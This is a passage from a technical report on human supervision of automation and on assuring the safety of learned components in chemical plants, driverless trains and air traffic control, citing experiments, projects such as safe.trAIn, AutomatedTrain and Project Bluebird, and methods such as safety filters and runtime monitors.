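The most practical remedy is to count events that are less serious and more frequent than accidents. Records examined after the collision near Reagan airport contained 15,214 close encounters, evidence of a risk that decades without such a collision had not revealed. A refinery can count how often staff switch a learned controller off, how often the shutdown system has to act, and how often a measurement comes near its limit. Ten manual takeovers in 1,000 hours would put the true rate between about 5 and 18 per 1,000 hours, precise enough to reveal a marked deterioration after retraining. However, a falling count may not mean that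 the controller has improved, because the count also falls when operators stop checking what the controller does.

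## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Operators may override a learned controller less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking it. Service records can't distinguish these explanations, but experimenters can, by making the automation fail on purpose and watching what people do. The results also inform risk calculations such as the one for the bursting vessel, which depended on q, the chance that the operator fails once the AI system has failed.

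### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this research goes back to a short paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but can only automate the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep the remaining tasks, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

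"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) cited laboratory studies of vigilance from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but operators may not notice when the alarm stops working. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

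Taking over from automation requires skill and up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot and make the plant swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an operator who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

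She also noticed that good automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if the outlet pipe of a column slowly clogs, the level controller keeps the level steady by opening the valve a little further each day, until the valve is fully open. She wanted automatic systems to flag such unusual movements and to fail obviously.

Experiments can test several parts of this argument. If it is right, people should be worse at spotting a problem that the automation misses than one they are looking for themselves. How well they perform after taking over control should depend on practice. They should also have trouble judging the computer's decisions, since it was installed because it decides better or faster than they do. Bainbridge did not predict that people would always trust the machine too much. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual at night unless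 managers were present.

### A conflict aid that is sometimes wrong

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested the first of these predictions on experienced, fully qualified controllers. An automated aid helped them with conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed way of working in which pilots and controllers share decisions. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second the aid was sometimes inaccurate, and they detected a particular conflict better by hand than with the aid.

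The two results are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a controller working alone misses 5 conflicts in 100, and so does the aid. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same conflict 1 time in 400. Now suppose that controllers who rely on the aid overlook half of the conflicts it fails to flag. Together they miss 1 conflict in 40. The company can truthfully report that the aid has halved the number of missed conflicts. But that number is ten times what it would be if the misses were independent, because controllers are now ten times as likely to miss a conflict that the aid fails to flag.

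The kind of help people get from automation also affects what they miss. In another air traffic simulation, some participants had automation that highlighted conflicts for them to solve, some had automation that solved conflicts itself, and some had both. The automation failed once during the experiment. When only the solving part failed, participants who still had working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had never had them. But when participants who had only the highlights lost them, their miss rate was 42 percentage points higher than that of people whose solving automation failed. A plausible reason is that people look where the highlights are and stop searching the rest of the screen. These results support HSE's advice to keep important alarms separate from the system they check, but a separate alarm that fails silently could also cause people to miss more.

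Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, pooled 12 studies for the FAA and estimated that an automated aid has to get about 65 per cent of its answers right before people do better with it than without it. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. They then scored the FAA's own conflict prediction tool, which looks up to 20 minutes ahead. It met the threshold only when they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored.

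That choice makes a large difference when conflicts are rare. The aid in the earlier example caught all 10 dangerous pairs among 100,000 and wrongly flagged about 100 others, so it was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Leaving out the harmless pairs it ignored, it was right 10 times out of 110, or 9 per cent. Controllers experience something close to the second figure because they see only the warnings. Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between performance and the share of warnings that are real.

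### Whose solution the controller accepts

Some aids also propose solutions, which controllers often dislike. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) at Delft University of Technology tested whether they object because the software solves conflicts differently from how they would. To separate the effect of a solution's style from that of its quality, his team had sixteen experienced controllers solve a set of conflicts by hand. Three weeks later, the controllers saw the same conflicts again, rotated on the screen so that they would not recognise them, with advice that seemed to come from automation. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

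The controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. On average, they responded to their own in 4.9 seconds and to their colleagues' in 5.9. Traffic affected acceptance almost as much. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of all advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure.

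All of this advice would have solved the conflict, so the experiment measured how often controllers agree with advice and not whether they catch bad advice, which matters more to a safety assessor. If the same controllers had received a dangerous proposal in heavy traffic, their extra willingness to accept advice would have been dangerous. The experiment also used two kinds of authority, one in which the software needed the controller's consent and one in which it acted after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. The analysis merged the two, so it can't show whether people check less carefully when silence counts as consent.

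In TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers and trainees the same conflict four times. Ten of them solved it the same way every time by at least one measure, for example by always turning the same aircraft. The thesis later found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to pass in front of the other aircraft or behind it, but not about whether to turn left or right or by how much. A replay may therefore copy a choice the controller made almost at random.

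In a separate comparison, the researchers told the same controllers that the advice came from a human controller in one run and from a machine in the other. The controllers said they slightly preferred the human adviser but didn't show this preference in their actions in the simulation. Only five took part, and a technical fault lost some of one controller's data, so the comparison could easily have missed a real bias.

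*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, calls this kind of human variability an indispensable asset rather than a defect, and says that few of the field's usual remedies would work without it. If two controllers would solve a conflict differently, the second may see a danger that the first overlooked, but software that copies the first controller's habits provides no such check. Westin himself warns that personalised software can gain people's trust regardless of how well it performs.

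### Advice from trained models

The replays stood in for AI that did not exist yet. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues replaced them with models in trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. One kind of advice imitated the individual controller, and another came from a network trained on the whole group's solutions. The third came from a reinforcement learning agent that had not learned from controllers and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

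Six repetitions of each conflict were too few to train a stable network for each controller, so the researchers instead derived each personal model from patterns they found in that controller's solutions.

One measure was how far controllers changed the advised distance between the two aircraft. In one Italian scenario, they changed the agent's advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles and personal advice by 1.62. In the matching Swedish scenario, they changed the agent's advice by 2.02 and personal advice by 0.70. But the agents differed, as the Italian one acted early and aimed for a gap of six to eight miles, while the Swedish one acted later and aimed for more than ten. Italian controllers also had no button for rejecting advice outright, although they could alter it.

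Westin and colleagues' data support the claim that controllers like advice whose separation distance is close to the one they would choose themselves. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, since a general-purpose optimiser sometimes happened to choose such a distance too.

The display showed either a bare heading, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or both with text stating the distance the system was aiming for. Contrary to expectation, more explanation had no significant overall effect on controllers' reactions, and there were signs that it made them less favourable. Seeing the target distance let controllers recognise that they disagreed with it.

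Researchers from the same project later drew up design guidelines. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, write that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. That may be true of whether controllers accept a system. But supervisors are there because nobody knows in advance whether the system will do the right thing, and an explanation that helps controllers reject poor advice is useful even if their approval falls.

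The guidelines also recommend giving advice before the controller has settled on a solution. This probably avoids conflicts with the software's advice, but it prevents the controller from reaching an independent answer. The opposite order also has a drawback. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

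### Time to take over

Bainbridge divides work between operators and automation mostly by how much time there is to respond. If a process can safely wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If that response can't be made reliable enough and a failure would be unacceptable, companies should not build the process.

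Operators in petrochemical plants often have minutes or longer to intervene. At Texas City the column filled for more than three hours. But operators also need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge's operators set aside a quarter to half an hour for this before taking control, which is longer than the average of 12 minutes' warning at Port Arthur. A shift operator who covers three times as many units because AI runs them will more often have to start without that understanding. In a runaway reaction, even a prepared operator may have too little time.

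In air traffic control, the short-term alert typically gives controllers up to two minutes' warning. The controllers in Delft needed about 5 seconds to answer a ready-made proposal, and at Überlingen the controller took nearly 8 seconds to speak his instruction. The crew then has to read it back and turn the aircraft. A controller who knows the traffic can do all this with a minute to spare, but one who has been supervising an automated system may first have to work out where fifteen aircraft are going. If the system fails altogether, that controller has to handle every conflict at once.

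A driver supervising an automated train has very little time to react to a hazard. A GoA2 metro train travelling at 60 km/h stops in about 116 metres if its emergency brake slows it at 1.2 m/s². A driver who reacts in 2 seconds adds 33 metres, and one who takes 5 seconds adds 83. If a person falls onto the track 160 metres ahead, the first driver stops in time and the second hits them at about 35 km/h. At 160 km/h on a main line, even an alert driver cannot stop for a person first seen 400 metres ahead.

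These figures are calculated, not measured from drivers. Simulator trials could supply the reaction times by surprising drivers with an obstacle after an hour or more of automatic running and comparing them with drivers who had been at the controls throughout. Bainbridge's half-hour limit makes a delay likely, but it comes from laboratory tasks in which almost nothing happens. A metro driver operates the doors and starts the train every couple of minutes, which may help keep them alert. A driver on a long main-line stretch under automatic operation has less to do, so I expect the limit to apply more fully there.

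A remote supervisor who looks after several trains is further behind, because they may not know of a danger until a train reports it, and then have to find out which train it is and where. If the train stops automatically whenever it cannot confirm that it is safe to continue, the supervisor can take as long as they need to diagnose the problem. The difficult decision is then whether to let the train move again. At Joo Koon, the following train had stopped correctly, but it hit the train ahead ten seconds after it moved off.

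### Students, experts and staged failures

Most of these trials were too short to test vigilance. The Delft scenarios lasted two minutes, with traffic at four times normal speed, and the later ones with trained models lasted two and a half minutes. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a 24-minute session, with eight minutes each of high automation, low automation, and high automation with malfunctions. That is longer, but still short of Bainbridge's half hour. A participant who had just been through it would also hardly be surprised by the next malfunction, whereas in a real centre years may pass between failures.

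The simulations also left out much of the job. In the Delft experiment, all aircraft flew at one height with no wind, and controllers sent instructions with a mouse instead of by radio, so there were no misheard clearances or blocked frequencies.

Only a participant's first surprise failure resembles real service, because afterwards people look out for the next. Each participant therefore provides only one realistic trial, so small samples of experts seriously limit any numerical claim. If 16 controllers each met one surprise failure and all of them caught it, the rule of three (3/n) would support a claim that controllers miss at most about 1 in 5 such failures. Claiming 1 in 10 takes about 30 people without a miss, and claiming 1 in 100 takes about 300, which is more controllers or refinery operators than most employers can spare for an afternoon.

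Students are easier to recruit than professional operators. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* used 204 undergraduates in Western Australia, half supervising a lower degree of automation and half a higher one. Samples of this size can reveal modest effects. But students have no professional skill to lose, so such experiments measure attention and short practice. Loss of skill takes months or years, and testing it would mean following the same operators from before the automation arrives until long after.

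Some indirect evidence suggests that manual skill matters. In simulated air traffic control, participants who were better at detecting conflicts by hand also stepped in faster and more accurately when the automation failed. Much of the difference between participants had other causes, so training manual skill would probably help but not be enough.

The open question for plants is whether AI advice weakens the judgement that companies rely on in an emergency. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for leaving mental work to a tool. HSE's priorities for 2026/27 include ThinkSHARP, research on the effects of cognitive offloading in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries. The most useful experiment for a refinery would give experienced operators an AI adviser for several weeks, then have the adviser confidently attribute a genuine high-level alarm to a faulty sensor. Comparing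 these operators' response with that of operators who had only the alarm would measure q directly.

### How much credit human supervision deserves

Companies often reassure regulators that a human stays in charge. How much that should reassure them depends on what the person has to do and how soon.

| | Petrochemical plants | Railways | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable credit** | Up to tenfold for a response to a specific, independent alarm | Doors, departures and unusual events at GoA2; deciding when a stopped train may move | Choosing and correcting clearances minutes ahead |
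| **Little or no credit** | Noticing unprompted that a controller is drifting | Backing up an obstacle detector within a few seconds | Catching a wrong automated clearance just before a collision |
| **Main condition** | Time to diagnose, and an alarm the AI cannot filter | The train stops by itself when in doubt | The controller already knows the traffic |

For plants, the experiments give no reason to raise HSE's tenfold ceiling on operator credit when the operator has an AI adviser. In air traffic control, the credit is harder to quantify. Controllers have an excellent record, but they earned it by making the decisions themselves and handling traffic all day. If software issued the clearances and the controller only watched, the company could not rely on that record.

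According to *Trustworthy AI* (2025), British controllers already work safely with tools that are not fully dependable, because they recognise when a tool is likely to be wrong and know a way around it. This is harder with a machine-learned component, because its mistakes may follow no pattern a person can remember. It is harder still if those mistakes change each time the component is retrained. Operators' training would need to show them the component's typical failures, and they would need to see any new ones after every update.

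Bainbridge also thought that operators would need to keep doing the work themselves, through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, would need the greatest investment in training.

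If operators at ENEOS practised on the real plant by running the column themselves for half an hour in every eight-hour shift, the 40 per cent saving in steam would fall to about 37.5 per cent. The larger objection is that every change between automatic and manual control is a small disturbance, and practice would add six changes a day to each column.

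## Tests of learned components and the systems that limit them

If a person can't reliably catch a learned component's mistake within seconds, its developers can instead justify confidence in it by testing it or by putting a simpler system around it that limits the harm its mistakes do. The better that system is, the less they have to prove about the learned component. The protection such a system can offer differs greatly between an obstacle detector on a train, a learned controller on a distillation column and an agent that issues clearances to aircraft.

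### Obstacles on open track

Driverless metros mostly keep people and objects off the track, but fencing main lines is not worth the cost, according to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023). A driverless main-line train therefore needs its own sensors to detect obstacles. At 160 km/h, these would have to reach about 1.5 kilometres, which is the stopping distance in the European Railway Agency's example.

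At 1.5 kilometres, a person half a metre wide fills fewer than two pixels in the image from a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 40-degree view. The view is about 1,090 metres wide at that range, so each pixel spans 27 centimetres. With a 10-degree lens the person fills nearly eight pixels, but the image leaves out most of what is beside the line and loses the track on curves. On a curve of 1,000 metres radius, a cutting wall 5 metres from the centre of the track limits the line of sight to about 200 metres for a camera, a laser scanner or a driver.

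The detector gives each possible obstacle a score, and engineers choose the score at which the train brakes. In an invented example, a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours. With a high threshold, the detector misses 5 people in 100 and triggers a needless emergency stop once in 1,000 hours. With a lower threshold, it misses 1 in 100 and triggers a needless stop once in 20 hours. Over 100,000 hours, the lower threshold detects four more people but causes 4,900 more needless stops, any of which could throw standing passengers to the floor.

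*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes an extreme case of this problem, in which a simulated train was safe but useless. Its learned detector reported so many nonexistent stop signals that the train stopped before the first false one and went no further.

A company can decide how many missed obstacles are acceptable by using the European option of comparing its system with an existing one, here the driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, note that hardly anyone had published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. They released 711 measurements from controlled experiments, recording reaction time and distance to the obstacle at various speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts.

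A detector that could detect objects as far away as drivers can would still do only part of a driver's job. *Beyond object identification* (2024) separates detecting an object from judging whether it calls for a response. A track worker standing clear of an approaching train and a child running towards the rails may be equally easy to detect, but they call for different responses.

### What safe.trAIn could not demonstrate

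The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for learned obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. According to the trade site RAILTARGET, it began in January 2022 with 17 partners, led by Siemens, and a budget of about €23 million. It ended in March 2025, according to *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025). The partners developed the train's system as a concept and tested it in a "virtual test field", according to the standards body DIN, so no train ran under its control.

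*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes a train that carries a camera, laser scanners, satellite positioning and a map. One network marks which parts of the image are track. Two learned detectors and a third that doesn't use machine learning look for obstacles. Software then combines their results to determine whether something is in the train's path.

The project's target was to be as good overall as a driver, who according to Zeller misses about one obstacle in 100. On a train that meets a person once in 1,000 hours, that rate would produce a hundred times as many misses as the European hourly limit allows. The project could aim for 1 per cent because it compared its system with a driver instead of using the hourly limit. On these invented figures, a driver who missed 1 in 100 would not meet the hourly limit either.

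Demonstrating a miss rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. A simulator can produce these in an afternoon, but the network may not respond to synthetic images as it would to real ones. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a project that worked from a list of 22 properties of AI that can undermine safety, such as wrong labels in the training data. For each property, the project set requirements and looked for evidence that it had the problem under control. Suitable methods already existed for many of them. The project could not show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real images, or that the detector was reliable in rare situations. It did not address the uncertainty of the model's outputs.

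These gaps seriously weaken the rest of the safety case. Without the link between synthetic and real images, thousands of simulated encounters provide little evidence of safety, and the rare situations are where one would expect a detector to miss people. Zeller and Schnitzer also write that experts have to set many of the thresholds by judgement, because it may not be clear how a given property affects the safety of the whole train.

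To find out what the networks respond to, the researchers tested whether one of them had learned the concepts "person on the rails" and "vehicle on the rails" as part of its category "obstacle". It had learned both in one of its layers, but the two concepts received identical scores, which Zeller takes as a sign that the network relied on a context common to both. The test did not identify that context, but if it were rails disappearing behind something, the network might detect a parked car well and a person lying beside the rail poorly.

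*Safe.trAIn*, an account by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led work on the safety case, reports that the project also produced a German specification for describing a railway's operating conditions. According to the account, technical inspection companies assessed the concept, but such an assessment falls far short of permission to operate.

### AutomatedTrain and the September 2026 demonstration

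A parallel project, AutomatedTrain, simplified the task enough that it needed no learned safety function. Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and seven other partners set out to move empty trains between the stabling yard and the station where service starts or ends. Engineers from the project described the design in the trade magazine Eisenbahningenieur (2025). The train runs at no more than 40 km/h on track without level crossings, and ETCS keeps it away from other trains. At that speed, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² stops in 62 metres. The wide-angle camera in the earlier example would show a person 100 metres away as 27 pixels across.

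The response depends on where the object is:

| Object | Response | Integrity required |
|---|---|---|
| **In the train's path, within emergency braking distance** | Horn, emergency brake, message to control centre | SIL 1 |
| **Beside the path and moving towards it** | Horn, ordinary braking, message | Basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1 |
| **In the path, farther away** | Horn, ordinary braking, message | None |
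| **Unauthorised people beside the line or at a distance** | Message | None |

Within emergency braking distance, the train brakes for any object above a certain size, such as a person, a tree or a shopping trolley. It compares detected objects with a digital map to ignore masts and platforms. This function does not need machine learning because it never has to tell a person from a tree. The engineers avoided machine learning here because the railway software standard makes it very hard to approve in a safety function. They allow learned software for tasks with no safety role, such as recognising high-visibility vests.

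The emergency brake command also bypasses the on-board ETCS computer, because changing that SIL 4 equipment would have been slow and expensive and a shorter chain of devices brakes sooner. After a stop, the train waits for the control centre to release it, since its sensors can't tell whether the obstacle is now under the coupling. According to *AutomatedTrain* (2025), from the German rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a person can currently make that judgement faster and more reliably.

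Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that the partners presented the train on 8 September 2026 at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau. According to Siemens' own *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, a Mireo regional train prepared itself, ran its checks, travelled from the depot to its starting station without a driver, and detected and reacted to obstacles on the way. Siemens concluded that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible, and Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) called the trip the first such run in an open system.

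That claim is much broader than the evidence. The train ran empty and slowly on a type of route chosen to exclude the hardest hazards, and Siemens published no count of missed obstacles or needless stops. Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain* had assigned the driverless runs to the company's test centre at Wegberg-Wildenrath. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that standardisation and authorisation still have to follow. Since the emergency braking function contains no machine learning, the demonstration provides no evidence about whether a learned detector is safe, though it does show that a railway can automate a useful job without one.

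The project planned to run its detector in the background on a Stuttgart commuter train while a driver drove. One train running 15 hours a day covers about 5,500 hours a year. That is enough to count needless brake commands, but at one person per 1,000 hours the train would encounter only five or six people a year, and would need 55 years to reach the 300 encounters required to support the 1 per cent figure.

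According to Railway Technology, a successor project, RemODtrAIn, will test AI-based obstacle detection in daily service on Berlin's commuter trains, and validation on vehicles is planned for 2028.

### A safety filter for a learned plant controller

A learned controller on a distillation column has an advantage over the obstacle detector, because engineers can write down what it must not do. They can say that the level has to stay between two heights, and an ordinary program can enforce that. Control engineers call such a program a safety filter. The learned controller proposes an action u. The filter predicts the state that would follow,

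x′ = f(x, u, w)

where x is the present state and w stands for disturbances that nobody controls. If x′ lies in the safe set S for every disturbance within stated bounds, the filter passes the action on unchanged. If not, it replaces u with the nearest action that meets the condition.

Suppose the base of a column has a cross-section of 10 square metres, and the safe set is any liquid level from 1 to 3 metres. Liquid flows in at 1.5 to 2.5 cubic metres a minute, and the outlet valve can release up to 4 cubic metres a minute. The filter acts once a minute. With the level at 2.85 metres, the learned controller proposes an outflow of 0.5. In the worst case, the column would gain 2 cubic metres in the next minute and the level would rise 20 centimetres to 3.05 metres, so the filter rejects the proposal. It instead sends the valve an outflow of 1.0, which limits the worst-case rise to 15 centimetres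 and keeps the level at or below 3 metres. The filter would have passed a proposal of 1.8 unchanged.

Looking one minute ahead is not enough if the valve is slow. Suppose its flow can change by only 0.5 cubic metres per minute each minute. Starting from closed, the valve needs five minutes to match the worst inflow, during which the level rises by 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres, half a metre in all. The filter therefore has to start opening a closed valve when the level reaches 2.5 metres. If it waits until 2.9 metres, no permitted action would keep the level below 3 metres at the worst inflow. Designers have to shrink the safe set until every state in it leaves a safe action available at the next step and every step after it. Mathematicians call such a set control invariant.

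The filter's guarantee is useful for safety assurance because it holds whatever the learned controller outputs. Testers can replace the controller with a program that always outputs the worst possible valve position, and if the filter still keeps the level within limits, they need no evidence about how the controller was trained. Developers can also retrain the controller without redoing the safety argument.

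But the guarantee holds only if x, f and the bounds on w are correct. A filter that relied on the faulty level transmitter at Texas City would have allowed nearly any control action. If the outlet pipe clogs, the valve no longer releases the flow that the model assumes. Engineers can allow for such errors by widening the bounds, but a filter with very wide bounds overrides the learned controller most of the time, and the steam savings are lost. A real column also has many linked temperatures, pressures and flows, and calculating an invariant set gets harder with every variable.

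A filter that shares its transmitter and computer with the learned controller does not count as an independent protection layer. The filter can make dangerous upsets rarer, but the shutdown system still needs its own instruments.

There is little evidence from working plants. The published safeguards on the ENEOS column were operators and separate safety instruments, so its record doesn't test a filter of this kind. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023), a proposal for urban trains, describes the lack of safety guarantees during training and operation as the main obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning.

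### Project Bluebird

In Britain, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing agents that would issue clearances themselves. Their Project Bluebird began with a simulator that draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for working airspace. A researcher gives the agent one or more of the 32 sectors around London, and the simulator replays real traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters the agent's airspace, the simulator stops replaying its recorded flight and simulates it instead.

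The simulated aircraft are deliberately unpredictable. Their climb rates and speeds come from physical equations combined with statistics learned from past flights, so two identical clearances can produce different climbs. The agent receives a wind forecast, but the aircraft fly through a different wind that it cannot observe. The simulated pilots respond with a delay, and researchers can make them misunderstand a clearance. The simulator can run 200 times faster than real time. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and aircraft straying into the airspace for future work, although those are the situations in which a real controller is hardest to replace.

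Simulator tests are only as reliable as the simulator, so the project treats the simulator as a system with its own assurance framework, described in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). In one check, the researchers fed the simulator the clearances that human trainees had given in three exam exercises and compared the flight paths with those in the training college's simulator. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In the worst exercise, 8 per cent of aircraft deviated by more than 2.5 nautical miles or 500 feet, and staff checked those by hand.

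In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) examined two agents much as NATS examines its trainees. New British controllers take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector, and pass exams they have not seen before. The agents took three of these exams, each half an hour long. Instructors graded them on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not on radio communication or human factors.

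Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors can grade a machine fairly by having at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were no less consistent about agents than about people. The researchers call this agreement strong, but I consider it moderate. One instructor's grade is still a rough measurement, which is presumably why a separate assessor makes the final decision.

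In exams in January 2025, an agent called Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and one called Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. After revisions, Hawk took exams again in August 2025 and was satisfactory in every area except safety. If the second round used the same exercises, some of the improvement may have come from the examiners' written comments on the first round.

Neither agent ever lost separation, but the examiners failed both on safety for not ensuring it, which means issuing clearances that remain safe even if the controller says nothing more. Hawk's examiner found one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The three exams total only an hour and a half, so by the rule of three, the absence of losses supports a claim of at most two losses an hour.

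For example, an aircraft at 26,000 feet has to climb above another flying level at 30,000, and their paths cross in four minutes. At the expected 2,000 feet a minute, the first aircraft will be at 34,000 feet when they cross, so the climb looks safe. If it is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, the two will be at the same height. A trained controller clears it to 29,000 feet and lets it continue climbing after they have passed.

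The comparison with human controllers therefore differed from what NATS had suggested earlier. In 2024 its technology chief said that controllers took half-hour turns with an agent and then scored it. He found it remarkable how safely the agents managed the traffic and said that keeping it flowing was harder (Mobile World Live, 2024). By August 2025, Hawk managed the flow well enough to pass and failed only on safety.

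Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned component. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for good routes with an optimisation algorithm. Reinforcement learning agents are in development, and Carvell and colleagues plan to give them the same exams when they are mature. The published grades establish a demanding test for trained agents but don't show how a trained agent would perform.

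### Coverage, unfamiliar inputs and proof

For all three components, testers have to decide how many situations to include. They usually divide the operating conditions into factors, such as light, rain, curvature and the posture of a person on the track. Ten factors with four values each give about a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pair of values at least once. These scenarios will reveal that a detector fails in rain at dusk, but can miss a failure that occurs only when a person is crouching in rain at dusk.

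At a minute each, a thousand computers could simulate all million combinations in about 17 hours. But each combination would include only one of the many ways a person can crouch, and the list would omit any factor that nobody thought of. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated scenarios are insufficient for air traffic control in any case, because they do not capture a trained controller's judgement.

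To handle situations outside the list, developers add a component that detects unfamiliar inputs. PROWL, which Fraunhofer IKS developed in safe.trAIn, starts from a large, general-purpose vision model. It stores typical features for each kind of object expected in the operating conditions, then flags any part of an image that matches none of them. In Zeller's examples, it correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was on the list. It also flagged people whose posture hid their usual features.

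For a train that can brake, flagging a person as an "unknown object" is nearly as good as recognising them. But a real railway is full of objects that nobody listed in advance, and a train that brakes for each of them makes no progress. Zeller describes distinguishing unfamiliar objects from background as an open challenge. Flagging the unfamiliar is much less useful in air traffic control, because the agent must still keep aircraft separated after declaring the situation unfamiliar.

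Formal verification aims to prove how a network behaves instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. In a common type of neural network, each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive (on), or zero if it is not (off). Once the on-off state of every neuron is fixed, the rest of the calculation is simple algebra. But a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and image networks are far larger.

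Tools therefore calculate with ranges instead of exact values, starting from a known range for each input and working out a range for each neuron and then the output. This is fast, but the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. For example, if two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1 and the output is their difference, the true output is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer, until the range for a large network is too wide to prove anything. Tighter methods take more computing time.

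The property developers want to prove matters as much as the size of the network. For a small controller with ten measurements, they can state a useful property, such as opening the outlet valve at least halfway whenever the level is above 2.9 metres. For a camera, nobody can write a formula that describes all images containing a person. Developers can prove at best that slight changes to the pixels of one particular image leave the answer the same, which does not cover an image of another person in different clothes. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes a method for verifying classification networks in driverless freight trains, but its design also uses redundant detection channels to reduce the failure rate.

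### How much a supervising system can take over

Runtime supervision moves part of the burden of assuring safety from the learned component to a system that engineers can specify. A monitor watches the component or the process it controls and hands over to a simple fallback when a limit is near. If the component and the supervision fail independently, the accident rate is the component's rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the probability that the supervision fails to stop one. With supervision that fails 1 time in 1,000, a target of 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour allows the component one dangerous error in 10,000 hours. A hundred units can support that claim by running for about two weeks without such an error, whereas they would need 34 years to support the target without supervision.

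A monitor can safely limit a learned component only if it has its own source of information, acts early enough, and has a safe state to put the system in. A plant's shutdown system usually meets these conditions. The company still has to show that upsets caused by the learned controller do not raise demands on the shutdown system above the rate its rating assumes. It also has to show that every serious hazard has a trip. There may be no trip for a slow drift into a combination of temperature and composition that corrodes the vessel, and a runaway reaction may be too fast for the shutdown system to stop.

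Trains have equally good supervision of speed and route. The ETCS braking curve is in effect a safety filter with an invariant set, because it only allows speeds from which the train can still stop within its movement authority. If a learned driving program accelerates at the wrong moment, ETCS applies the brakes, so the developers have to prove very little about the program beyond punctuality and comfort.

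The movement authority does not mean that the track is free of people or fallen trees. Track circuits and axle counters detect trains, so if the obstacle detector misses a person, no independent system will trigger the brakes, even though stopping is safe. The researchers who tested the stop-signal detector could add a shield that stopped the train if the detector found no signal where a map showed one. They describe cases the shield does not cover, in which a missed signal could still let the train overrun. The same kind of shield would not work for detecting people, because no map shows where they will be.

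A second detector of a different kind is the closest substitute, and safe.trAIn and the freight-train design both rely on one. As with two versions of a program, the gain depends on how often both fail together. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, so developers would have to measure how often both miss the same person.

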